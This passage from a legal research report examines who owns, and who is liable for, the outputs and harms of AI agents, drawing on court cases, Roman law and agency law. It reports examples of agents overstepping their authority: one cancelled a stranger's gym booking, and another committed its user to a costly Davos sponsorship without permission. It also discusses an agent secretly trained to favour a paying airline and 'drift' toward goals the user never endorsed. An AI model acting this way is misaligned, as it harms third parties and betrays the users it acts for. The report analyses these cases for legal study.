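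Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. The court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) says the court also held that the lyrics memorised in the model were themselves infringing copies. OpenAI could therefore be liable even if no user asked for a song.

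The ruling isn't final, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The reasoning about output also depends on how little the users had done. A user who pasted in half a song and spent an hour getting around the filters would have a weaker case for blaming OpenAI.

Two Chinese courts reached decisions in 2024 about images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In the first case, a website let customers generate pictures, some of which closely resembled the character. The Guangzhou Internet Court held the website's operator (the deployer, in this report's terms) liable, even though it hadn't trained the model and was buying access to it from another company. The court faulted the operator for having no complaints system and for not warning users about infringement, and awarded 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

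In the second case, users of a different platform uploaded Ultraman pictures and trained small add-on models to reproduce him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had helped its users infringe because it should have known what they were doing and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. After *Cox*, a US platform in the same position could argue that this kind of failure doesn't make it a contributory infringer.

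The Chinese cases are reasonably consistent, and neither decision depended on who owned the pictures. The Guangzhou users had asked a ready-made service for pictures, and the court treated the service as the infringer. The Hangzhou users had supplied the infringing material themselves, and the court treated the platform as having helped them infringe.

### Should the AI itself be the infringer?

In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, the legal scholar Goodyear (2024) suggests that courts should treat the AI system as the direct infringer. He imagines a student named Shane who asks Claude for a love song and receives lyrics similar to a Taylor Swift hit. Shane wanted a generic song, and Anthropic had no interest in producing an infringing one. When a machine makes the copy, US courts decide who infringed by looking for volition, meaning who caused the copying, or as one court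 put it, "who actually presses the button?" Goodyear thinks that in most such cases neither the user nor the developer caused the copying in the relevant sense, because the model determined the words.

Goodyear would therefore make the AI a legal person for this purpose, much as the law does with companies. The AI has no money, so any payment would come from people liable for its infringement. A developer that learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, would have to prevent similar outputs or become liable. Goodyear calls this "notice-and-revision". Developers and users would also be liable if they encouraged the AI to infringe. Since *Cox*, a US court would find it difficult to adopt notice-and-revision without new legislation, because that rule makes a company liable for what it knew and failed to fix.

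The Copyright Office refuses to register AI output because neither the user nor the developer controls the expression enough to be its author. Goodyear argues that, without that control, they shouldn't automatically be liable for the expression either. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the model generates the lyrics, but much less so once Shane posts a recording on YouTube, because distributing a work takes no creativity and can still infringe, as selling pirated films does.

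In *AI and Copyright Law*, a pair of replies in Issues in Science and Technology, a management professor at New York University argues that users should answer for infringing output, as people do when they misuse a photocopier. The professor says Shane could have checked the lyrics with plagiarism-detection software before posting the song. Developers could help by building similar checks into their products, but the user would still bear the main responsibility.

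This is reasonable advice for lyrics, where a search can find matching lines. It is harder to follow for a photograph or a few hundred lines of code, particularly when the user doesn't know what the developer trained the model on. The photocopier comparison also overlooks that someone using a photocopier supplies the original, which the café owner never had. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for much the same reason.

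In the other reply, a law professor at the University of Texas calls AI personhood a "conceptual scarecrow" whose only purpose is to limit what developers owe. He would instead apply negligence, requiring developers to take reasonable precautions when they design their systems. He argues that liability for every infringing output would lead developers to block too many lawful uses, because they receive only part of the value of those uses. He considers a duty merely to respond to complaints too weak, because developers' design choices affect how often infringement happens.

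### Liable for an output that nobody owns

Suppose the photographer sues the café owner and wins $10,000. If the agent designed the whole poster from a short prompt, the café owner has no copyright in it under the Copyright Office's approach. A rival café could copy any part of the design that didn't come from the photograph without her permission. If she uses an ordinary consumer subscription, she also lacks the indemnity for infringing output that OpenAI gives some business customers, so she would have to pay the whole $10,000 herself.

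If she added her own creative work, she would hold a copyright in those additions, but US law doesn't protect any part of a work that unlawfully uses someone else's material. The more the poster depends on the photograph, the less of the poster she can own and the stronger the photographer's claim against her.

The café owner printed the posters and put them up, so she should be liable to the photographer, but she wouldn't be if liability followed copyright. The better reasons for making her pay are that she distributed the copies and that they may have brought customers into her café. The second reason would apply equally to a user whose agent had produced nothing that anyone could own.

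## Reasons to put benefit and liability on the same party

The café owner's gain from her poster is only one possible reason to make her liable. Supporters of putting benefit and liability on the same party can also argue that liability makes owners more careful, that owners usually have control, and that a victim needs one party to sue. Each argument assumes something about owners that is often true with cars and dogs but less often true with AI agents.

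### Fairness

The fairness argument is that whoever benefits from an activity should also bear its burdens, a principle lawyers express in the Latin maxim *qui sentit commodum sentire debet et onus*. English courts have applied it to land. In *Halsall v Brizell* (1957), the court held that homeowners on a private estate in Liverpool couldn't use its roads and drains without contributing to their upkeep, even though only earlier owners had promised to pay. In *Rhone v Stephens* (1994), the House of Lords confined the rule to cases where the burden relates to the benefit and the owner can escape the burden by giving up the benefit.

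Paying a share of upkeep is also a much smaller burden than compensating a stranger. Homeowners who help repair a road don't become liable for every crash on it.

For AI agents, the argument assumes that the owner of the output is the one who gains. Suppose the bookkeeping agent saves the accounting firm $1,000 a month in wages. The firm pays the software company $300 a month for the agent, and the software company pays the developer $100 of that. Before other costs, the firm is $700 better off, the software company $200 and the developer $100. If liability were divided in proportion to these gains, they would bear $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000 of the supplier's $100,000 loss. Fairness therefore supports making the firm liable along with the others, but not alone. Even this division is questionable, because a careless developer would owe less just because it charged less.

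The argument is more persuasive as a comparison between the firm and the supplier. If nobody was careless, someone innocent has to bear the loss. The firm at least chose to run the agent for its own profit, while the supplier had no say in that choice and gained nothing from it.

### Incentives

Suppose an agent can do a job worth $500 to a user, with a 1% chance of causing a stranger a $100,000 loss. The expected harm is $1,000, twice what the job is worth. A user who keeps the $500 will go ahead anyway unless they also have to pay for the harm.

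Making the user liable works only if she knows the odds and can pay for the harm. If she has just $5,000 to lose, her own expected loss is $50, so she goes ahead anyway. It also helps if she can make the agent safer. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of someone who can't program and has an AI write software for her. An attacker then exploits a flaw that she couldn't have recognised. Liability might lead her to hire a reviewer or abandon the project, but it wouldn't help her spot the flaw herself.

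The same reasoning can support making parties other than the output's owner liable. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI companies should bear the costs of the risks they impose on society. They would give separate duties to those who design, train, host and use AI, based on what each does, not on who owns the output.

### Control

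The owner of a van decides who drives it and when to service it, so ownership is good evidence of control. With AI agents, different parties tend to own the output and control the system. A user may own a report, while the developer keeps the model that wrote it and can change it overnight. The user controls the task and the agent's permissions, but she would still control them if the developer owned the report. A court that cares about control can examine who had it directly, without relying on ownership.

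Courts and prosecutors can also overestimate a person's control over a system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The system had failed to classify the hazard correctly, and the safety driver did not intervene. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing one. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. Mukherjee and Chang cite the case as an example of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

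Ownership of the car would have been a better guide to responsibility here than who was behind the wheel. But Uber had also designed the test and hired the driver, and those are stronger reasons to hold it responsible than its ownership of the car.

### One party to sue

Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, discuss a surgeon who operates with a surgical robot. After an injury, it may be impossible to tell which of the two made the harmful decision. Heine and Quintavalla suggest treating such a pair as a single entity for liability, so that a victim knows whom to approach.

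Making the output's owner the single liable party works only if the victim can find the owner and the owner can pay. The stranger at the Melbourne gym would have seen only that their place was gone, with nothing to connect the loss to Andrew. In the US, many outputs have no copyright owner. Making the deployer or the developer liable instead would be just as simple, and those companies are often easier to find.

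Roman law had a rule of this type that didn't require ownership. A passer-by hit by something thrown from a building could sue whoever lived there, even if someone else had thrown it. Cursi (2026), in *IA*, traces the rule to the need for safe streets as multi-storey housing spread. Roman jurists presumed that the occupant had supervised the household badly, and didn't let the occupant prove otherwise. The occupant could find out who had thrown the object more easily than the passer-by could, so control and information explain the rule well.

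### What Roman masters gained and owed

Scholars often compare AI agents with Roman slaves, who made decisions for their masters' profit but had no legal personality. Slaves were human beings, and Heine and Quintavalla say that Roman law offers no blueprint for AI. Roman law is still useful here because it dealt in detail with both what masters gained from their slaves' actions and what they owed because of them.

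Nearly everything a slave acquired belonged to the master, even if the master didn't know about it, but at first the master owed nothing on the slave's contracts. Outsiders were therefore reluctant to trade with slaves. As slave-run businesses spread after the second century BC, the magistrates in charge of litigation gradually created ways to sue masters.

How much a master owed depended mainly on what he had authorised. If he had ordered a particular deal, he owed the full amount. If he had put a slave in charge of a shop or a ship, he owed every debt that fell within that appointment. If he had only let the slave manage a fund, called the *peculium*, he owed no more than the fund contained, and he could first deduct what the slave owed him. If the fund held 80 coins and the slave owed him 30, he could keep 30, leaving 50 for the other creditors. But if he knew the slave was trading with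 the fund, he lost this priority over the money in the business and had to share it with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed.

Another remedy tied liability to benefit. If a slave borrowed ten gold coins and used five to pay the master's own creditor, the master owed the lender those five, even if he had authorised nothing. He owed the other five only as far as the fund could cover them.

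Heine and Quintavalla would adapt this remedy for people who work closely with AI. If nobody can tell whether the person or the AI caused a breach of obligations, an owner who benefited would compensate the injured party, and could then try to recover the money from the producer or programmer. This gives the victim someone to sue. But the Roman remedy made the master pay only up to the value he had received. On the same basis, the accounting firm would owe the supplier perhaps a month's savings of $700 towards a loss of $100,000. Making the firm pay more would require a further reason, such as its control over the agent.

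Ownership doesn't fit the Roman rules on contracts well either. The shop and ship remedies applied even if the manager was a free man or somebody else's slave. For a ship, the defendant was the person who took its daily profits, who might only have rented it. Taking the profits therefore made someone liable only if they had also appointed the manager.

In Roman law, when a slave committed a theft or damaged property, the master could either pay the damages or hand over the slave. The claim followed the slave, so if someone bought him after the theft, the victim sued the buyer. The buyer couldn't have prevented the theft, which makes this a close precedent for liability based on ownership alone.

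Cursi argues that legal power explains the rule better than ownership does. For a long time, the rule also covered free sons, who were under their father's power but were not his property. For this reason, she considers the comparison between slaves and AI misleading. Her point about sons is good, but it doesn't show that practical control mattered, since the buyer had none when the theft took place.

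The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has considered giving AI applications a digital *peculium*, a fund that limits what an owner could owe. A Roman lender could ask about the fund before lending and refuse if it was too small. The supplier whose records the agent wiped had no such chance, because it never agreed to deal with the agent. A fund of $10,000 would leave $90,000 of the supplier's $100,000 loss uncovered.

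### Keepers of animals

Under Roman law, if a horse kicked someone, its owner could choose to pay for the damage or hand over the horse. If a bear escaped, however, its owner immediately lost ownership, and the victim couldn't use this remedy against the former owner. Liability tied strictly to ownership could therefore end just as the animal became most dangerous.

Under England's Animals Act 1971, an animal's keeper can be either its owner or the person in possession of it, and remains the keeper after the animal escapes until somebody else takes over. A similar rule would make sense for a user who stops monitoring an agent but leaves it running on a server.

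Under the usual US rule, the possessor of a domestic animal is strictly liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it is abnormally dangerous. The owner of a dog that has bitten two visitors has information that the owner of a quiet dog lacks. The rule depends on possession and information, so someone looking after the dog could be liable without owning it.

German law on harm caused by animals goes against the idea that benefit should bring liability. The keeper of a pet is strictly liable for any harm the pet does, but a farmer whose cow injures someone can escape liability by proving reasonable care, because the cow serves the farmer's livelihood. Benefit still has some influence, since courts consider who has the use of an animal when deciding who its keeper is.

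Another problem with comparing AI agents to slaves and animals is that the developer of a commercial agent owns the model, while the user gets whatever rights exist in the output. Roman masters owned both the slave and what the slave acquired, and a farmer usually owns both the cow and the milk. If owning a dangerous thing justifies liability, these examples support holding the developer liable at least as much as the user.

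### Profit without liability

Suppose someone buys $1,000 of shares in a chemical company and collects dividends for years. The company then pollutes a river and collapses, owing $5 million. The shareholder loses the $1,000 but owes the victims nothing. One reason for this limit is that ordinary shareholders don't run the factory. Another is that few people would invest if they could lose their homes over a company they knew little about. Heine and Quintavalla describe limited liability as a deliberate choice, made to raise capital for colonial trade and industry.

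Control doesn't fully explain who is liable, because limited liability normally protects even a sole shareholder who runs the company. Courts do hold some owners liable for abusing the company's separate status, such as by draining its money. Ability to pay is often a reason to hold shareholders liable, since they may be much richer than the failed company.

Car rental companies also profit from their cars without being liable for every accident. The Graves Amendment, a US federal law from 2005, stops victims from suing a rental company merely because it owns the car. The company remains liable for its own negligence, such as renting out a car with faulty brakes. In New York, a man who lends his car to a cousin for free can be liable for her careless driving, but a company that rents her the same car isn't.

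A car rental company owns the car, profits from renting it, and usually has more money than a private owner who lends a car. Neither controls how the borrower drives. Politics is a better explanation than ownership, profit, wealth or control for why Congress shielded only the companies from liability, since it acted after rental and leasing companies complained about the cost of large verdicts. An AI developer that charges monthly for access to its model could ask for similar protection.

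A homeowner who hires an independent roofer keeps the new roof, but usually owes nothing if the roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by. There are exceptions for some especially dangerous work and for carelessness in choosing the roofer. The roofer decides how to do the job, knows its dangers and can insure against them. Control and information explain this result much better than ownership does.

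Rights and liability go together in employment. A US employer owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs, and is also liable for harm they carelessly cause at work. Courts decide who is an employee for both purposes largely by how much control the employer has. A freelance writer normally keeps the copyright unless she agrees otherwise in a contract. Transferring ownership of the output doesn't by itself transfer liability. If a magazine buys the copyright from her, it doesn't become liable for her driving on the way to an interview.

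### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. Such a machine can act in ways that its manufacturer couldn't foresee and its user couldn't control, so neither seems to be at fault, and the victim has no one to hold responsible.

Mukherjee and Chang describe a related problem, the "enterprise responsibility gap", in which a company profits from an agent but escapes liability because nobody can trace the harm to a decision the company made. Their example is a hiring agent that begins to discriminate against some applicants. The bias might come from the training data, the employer's settings or the agent's later adaptation, and no employee intended it. They acknowledge that US discrimination law can already make an employer liable for a vendor's tool, which makes the example less troubling.

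The best argument for using benefit as a fallback is that when a court can't find anyone at fault, it can still identify someone who profited. But the developer and the deployer profit too, so the court would still have to choose between them and the user, or divide the loss.

Ayres and Balkin would close much of the gap without asking who benefits. They would judge the people behind AI systems by objective standards, such as whether those people took reasonable care, because the systems don't have intentions as humans do. A company also couldn't lower its duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. This approach would help when someone had been careless, but it wouldn't cover accidents that reasonable care couldn't prevent unless the law applied strict liability to them.

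### One principle for rights and responsibility

Mukherjee and Chang have the most developed theory that covers both rights and liability. It starts from "fluid agency", their term for a combination of three features. An agent's steps are partly random, so the same request can lead to different results. The agent responds to the whole history of its work with a user as well as to the latest instruction. It also adapts to feedback. If a researcher keeps choosing peer-reviewed articles, for example, the agent may start to favour them without being told.

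The user adapts as well, picking up ideas and phrases from the agent. This makes it hard to tell the user's contributions from the agent's, a problem Mukherjee and Chang call "unmappability". Logs don't solve it, because they record what each side wrote but not where an idea began.

They argue that rules based on separate contributions don't work when the contributions can't be told apart. A court can't give a user copyright in only her own part of a report if nobody can identify that part. Having one rule for separable works and another for blended ones wouldn't solve the problem, because courts would still have to decide which works were separable.

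Their solution, "functional equivalence", treats human and machine contributions alike when assigning rights and responsibility. It is a practical default for when reasonable record-keeping can't settle who did what, and it doesn't imply that machines are the moral equals of people.

In copyright, the human director would be presumed to be the author only if they kept records of prompts and edits and certified that a human had reviewed and approved the final version. An opponent could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the AI had worked without meaningful human direction. In patent law, the inventor would be the person who directed the research, checked the result and put the invention into practice, even if the AI produced the crucial idea.

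For harm in high-risk areas, Mukherjee and Chang lean towards strict liability for developers and wider liability for organisations that deploy AI. Companies could reduce their liability by showing that they followed good practice in testing, monitoring and oversight. Users would still be liable in negligence for foreseeable misuse.

Suppose a self-employed physiotherapist and an AI agent write an exercise plan together over several weeks, and the plan injures a patient. Nobody can tell which of them first suggested the harmful exercise. If the physiotherapist directed the work, kept records and approved the plan, she would hold the copyright. If the law classed this use as high-risk, the developer could be strictly liable to the patient. The physiotherapist might also be liable if she had ignored an obvious danger.

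The same principle can produce both results because it only rules out asking where each contribution came from. Courts still need another question, and Mukherjee and Chang choose a different one for each purpose. For rights, they ask who directed and approved the work, and for harm, who was best placed to manage the risk beforehand. A hospital that uses its own agent to write its own reports might be the answer to both. The physiotherapist directed the plan, but she couldn't have retrained or tested the model as the developer could.

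They reject a special new right in AI output partly because it "breaks the essential link between rights and responsibility", leaving it unclear who would have to warn people or recall a faulty output. Yet their own proposal can also separate the two, giving the physiotherapist the right and the developer most of the liability. They could answer that their scheme at least assigns both to someone. That concern is a good reason to make sure every harm has a responsible party, but it doesn't require that party to be the owner.

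The claim that contributions can't be separated is also more convincing for authorship than for harm. A court has to ask whose expression a passage is to decide who wrote it. But if a software company's agent wiped a supplier's records, the court can judge whether the company was careless by asking whether a confirmation step would have prevented the deletion. It doesn't need to know whether the idea of deleting the records came from the user's feedback or the model's training.

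*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) develops a method for this kind of inquiry. A court would examine the goals an agent pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as indirect evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind it. The court would then map how those people and their AI systems influenced one another, and divide the blame.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's instruction was lawful and very general. If the evidence showed that the developer let the agent launch others without any check on what they copied, a court could place most of the blame on the developer, even though the user would hold any copyright in the report.

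## Agency law and the user as principal

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), agency law settles who gets the gains and who is liable for the harm. A principal can enforce the deals an agent makes but also has to honour them, and may have to pay strangers whom the agent injures. Agency law comes closer than any other existing body of law to the claim that whoever owns an AI agent's output should also be liable for the harm it causes. If users are the principals of their AI agents, supporters of this claim can argue that courts only need to apply rules they already have.

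That argument has two problems. Principals aren't liable for everything their human agents do, and on the usual view software can't be an agent in the legal sense.

### How agency works between people

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, an agency relationship exists only if the principal shows that they want the agent to act for them and the agent agrees. Someone who mows a neighbour's lawn as a surprise is not the neighbour's agent, because the neighbour never asked them to. The agent must also be under the principal's control, so the principal can give new instructions and end the arrangement.

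An agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told them to do and anything else they can reasonably take those instructions to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant could send it by FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or the US Postal Service for $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because the boss stressed the urgency and gave no other directions. If the assistant paid the $150, the boss has to reimburse them.

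Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that an agent has authority. Suppose a wholesaler privately tells its purchasing manager to spend no more than $5,000 on any order, but the manager orders $8,000 of brake pads from a supplier unaware of the limit. The wholesaler probably owes the full $8,000, because it gave the manager a job that normally includes placing such orders. It can then pursue the manager for disobeying.

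The wholesaler also gets the brake pads, and can sue if the supplier doesn't deliver them. If the supplier secretly paid the manager $500 for placing the order, the wholesaler can claim that too. Agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from taking a material benefit from a deal made on the principal's behalf (Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*).

A principal can also ratify an act, which means approving it after the event, even if the agent had no authority for it. If the wholesaler discovers an unauthorised order and knowingly keeps and sells the brake pads, it has probably ratified the order and owes the price. It can't keep the pads that sell well and refuse to pay for the rest. Ratification can also make a principal liable for an agent's wrongs. This is agency law's best support for the pairing claim, since knowingly keeping a benefit can itself create liability.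 But the principal must know the important facts, and can usually avoid liability by refusing the benefit.

When an agent injures a stranger, the principal is liable if they authorised or ratified the wrong, or were careless in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Employers are also vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer forbade the conduct.

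### When the principal doesn't pay

A florist is liable if its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a delivery. It is usually still liable if the driver has turned two streets off the route to buy a coffee, which lawyers call a "detour". If the driver takes the van to a beach 60 miles away for the afternoon and hits a cyclist there, the trip is a "frolic", and the florist owes nothing as an employer, even though it earned money from that morning's deliveries.

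A client usually isn't liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, such as a roofer who drops a tile from a homeowner's roof. The client specifies the result but, unlike an employer, leaves the method to the person doing the work.

This distinction could reward carelessness if applied to AI agents. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators of AI programs could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". A user who approved every step would look like an employer, while one who gave the agent a goal and left it unsupervised would look like a client.

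### An agent that nobody can sue

The Restatement says that computer programs cannot be principals or agents, and that "at present" they are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule as technology advances, and that some scholars already want courts to treat a computer like a human agent when people use it like one. Kolt uses agency law to identify the problems AI agents cause, but doesn't argue that it applies to them directly.

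The first objection to treating an AI as a legal agent is that it is not a legal person and so can't consent to the relationship. Desai and Riedl add that it doesn't fear the penalties that deter human agents. A disloyal human agent can lose their pay and be made to return their profits and pay punitive damages. An AI agent has no pay or property to lose, and its principal can't enforce a duty against it.

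A victim also can't sue an AI agent, and this undermines the limits on a principal's liability. The cyclist at the beach can't recover from the florist but can still sue the driver. If a court excused a user because an AI agent had gone on a frolic, there would be no agent to sue, and the victim would bear the whole loss unless another rule made the developer or deployer pay. Contract law has a similar gap. When a human agent hides that they are acting for someone else, the other side can hold the agent personally to the deal, but that right is worth nothing against software.

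Calling the AI a tool creates a different problem, because a company could then reduce its liability by replacing staff with AI agents. A travel company is liable for a careless booking clerk even if the company itself did nothing wrong. If it replaces the clerk with an AI agent that makes the same mistakes, and the law treats the agent as a tool, an injured customer may have to prove that the company was careless in choosing or supervising it.

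Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards to prevent this. The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A principal couldn't escape a contract by saying they didn't know what the AI was doing. A company that used AI for fiduciary work, such as managing a client's savings, would owe the client the highest standard of care.

On one reading of this proposal, a court would compare the AI agent's conduct with that of a careful person and make the company pay if the agent fell short. On the other, the court would ask whether the people at the company took reasonable care in choosing, training and supervising the agent. Suppose the travel company took every reasonable precaution and its agent still booked a family into the wrong city. The company would pay on the first reading, as it would for a human clerk, but not on the second. Passages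 in Ayres and Balkin's essay support each reading. Only the first would fully stop companies from reducing their liability by switching to software.

Desai and Riedl object to language that ascribes intentions to software. They worry that talking about software as if it were a person could lead to legal personhood for software, which could shield the companies behind it from liability. They acknowledge, though, that Ayres and Balkin put responsibility on the people who use AI.

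### Moffatt v. Air Canada and Mobley v. Workday

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. This was wrong, and the airline refused the discount. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", according to the decision, which Desai and Riedl quote.

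Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, since employers are often liable for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so it didn't need to decide whether software can be a legal agent. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind the courts.

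In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplied screening software to employers, rather than the employers themselves. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software, and says he was turned down every time. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

US discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent, because Mobley had alleged that employers handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools had discriminated.

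The alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can sign contracts, owe duties and pay damages, so the ruling avoids the objections to treating software as an agent. But the ruling depends on the wording of discrimination statutes and may not help victims of other harms. It also fits badly with the idea that only the owner should pay, because the employers got whatever value the screening had and Workday may have to pay for the harm.

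### Contracts made by electronic agents

US legislatures dealt with contracts made by automated agents more than 20 years ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act or respond without a person reviewing what it does. UETA's drafters regarded such a program as a tool of the person using it, despite calling it an agent. Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version, under which two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises these contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

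*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

A human assistant with the same instructions would probably have lacked actual authority to buy the sponsorship. The organisers might have had a case based on apparent authority if Heyneman's conduct had made the offer look genuine, for example if he had let the assistant write from his email account. Treating the AI as a tool could make his position worse, because the organisers could then argue that the message came from him.

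UETA's rule for mistakes covers people who make an error when dealing with someone else's automated system, but not people whose own agent makes one. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 while ordering lamps from an automated shop can cancel if the shop gave them no chance to correct the error. They must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and not have used them. A customer whose own agent orders 100 lamps by mistake has to rely on ordinary contract law, which offers little help if the seller had no reason to suspect an error.

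These statutes also concern only contracts. They say nothing about whether a user must compensate a stranger whose booking an agent cancels.

### Authority, loyalty and the limits of analogy

Kolt uses agency law to explain why AI agents are hard to govern even when nobody has been harmed yet. Suppose a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the agent has to use discretion. It may know much more about what it is doing than the user, and it might also hand work to other agents. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent or in an emergency, and it is unclear how either condition would apply to software.

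The usual ways to manage human agents don't work well for AI agents. A company can give its chief executive shares so that both profit when the price rises, but an AI agent has no use for shares. Kolt also points out that AI agents often fail because they aren't competent at a task, which a better incentive wouldn't fix. Giving AI agents financial interests might create the conflicts that agency law tries to prevent.

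Kolt would therefore have a court or legislature consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it, as well as who was to blame. For a consumer's agent, the first two considerations will often favor holding the developer liable, even though the user gave the instruction and owns the output. They conflict when a rich developer had no practical way to prevent a harm that a poor user could easily have avoided, and Kolt doesn't say which should take priority.

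Applying the rules for human agents to AI could also have bad side effects. An agent with special skills must use them, so a specialist adviser has to meet a higher standard than a generalist. Kolt warns that if an AI tax agent had to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose assistant doing the same tax return, large developers might stop making specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with less money for safety.

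Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because they treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and think engineering can prevent many of them. AI agents often deal with other companies through an API, an interface that determines which requests one program will accept from another. An agent can't buy blueberries from a shop unless the shop's systems accept the order. The shop can demand proof of payment or limit the size of an order, so Desai and Riedl think fears of agents running up million-dollar bills are exaggerated. They would also train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest, much as the duty of loyalty requires people to do.

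This protection works well for online shops with a strong interest in getting paid. It worked badly at the Melbourne gym, whose booking system let one customer's agent cancel another customer's place. Gupta (2026) says in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* that many small businesses have similar security gaps. These businesses would have to fix their systems before their customers could rely on this protection.

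### Developers as shadow principals

Agency law usually assumes that the principal is the one giving orders. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that this assumption leaves out the developer, which has "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an agent that is supposed to be acting for its user. Lee argues that the presence of these "shadow principals" undermines the aims of agency law, but would adapt the law's existing tools rather than abandon them.

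Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the developer has secretly trained it to favour an airline that pays the developer commission. A human travel agent who took a secret commission would have to hand it over to the customer. Here the commission goes to the developer, which never agreed to act as the user's agent. The user can't sue the software for disloyalty and may struggle to bring that claim against the developer.

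The existing rule that two or more principals can appoint the same agent might help. If the developer and the user were both principals, a third party harmed by the agent could try to hold both responsible. The developer would reply that it supplied a product and had no say in the task. That argument is fairly strong if the user asked for something harmful, but much weaker if the request was harmless and the harm came from how the developer had trained the agent to carry out such requests.

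Lee's idea is awkward for the pairing claim because shadow principals have influence without owning the output.

### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao asks how the harmful step related to what the user and the agent were planning to do together. This approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studied how people coordinate their plans, but Yao doesn't claim that AI agents share plans as people do.

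When someone uses AI as a tool, they control each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Agency law adds little here, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply.

Joint planning takes two forms. In one, the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, as Heyneman's did. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, so the user generally wouldn't be liable for the agent's methods unless the user controlled or knowingly approved them. In the other, the AI gives advice and the person acts on it. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A professional has to check a consultant's advice, but the developer might share the blame if its product presented guesses as established facts.

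In drift, the agent starts to pursue an aim that the user never endorsed. Yao treats this as a frolic. The user's liability for the agent's conduct ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

A court would distinguish joint planning from drift by examining the log of what the user and agent did. It would look for a goal set by a person, steps connecting that goal to the harm, and evidence of whether the agent stayed within its permissions. It would also check whether the agent asked for confirmation before risky acts, such as those that were irreversible or affected a stranger. An unauthorised method still counts as joint planning if it served the user's goal.

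The developer or deployer often controls the log and may also be the defendant. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records were missing or incomplete. This approach is sensible, but it helps less when users run open-source agents on their own computers and can delete the logs.

The comparison with contractors is the weakest part of the scheme. A homeowner can avoid liability for a roofer partly because the roofer is a separate business that can pay for the damage. An AI agent isn't, so Yao puts the developer or deployer in the roofer's place. That may often be right, but the contractor rule doesn't justify it. Yao also recognises that a user who knowingly gives an agent blanket authority may deserve a share of the blame, which gives users less reason to leave agents unsupervised.

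### The gym booking under two instructions

Reports of the Melbourne case differ on whether Andrew asked to move up the waitlist before or after the agent removed the stranger. In both versions he gained one place and held the same rights in the agent's messages. Any difference in his liability must therefore depend on when he asked.

Australian courts would apply their own rules, but the US rules show how much the instruction matters. The table is based on the assumption that removing the stranger would be a wrong if a human assistant did it.

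| Basis for making Andrew liable | He had asked only for bookings | He had already asked to move to the top |
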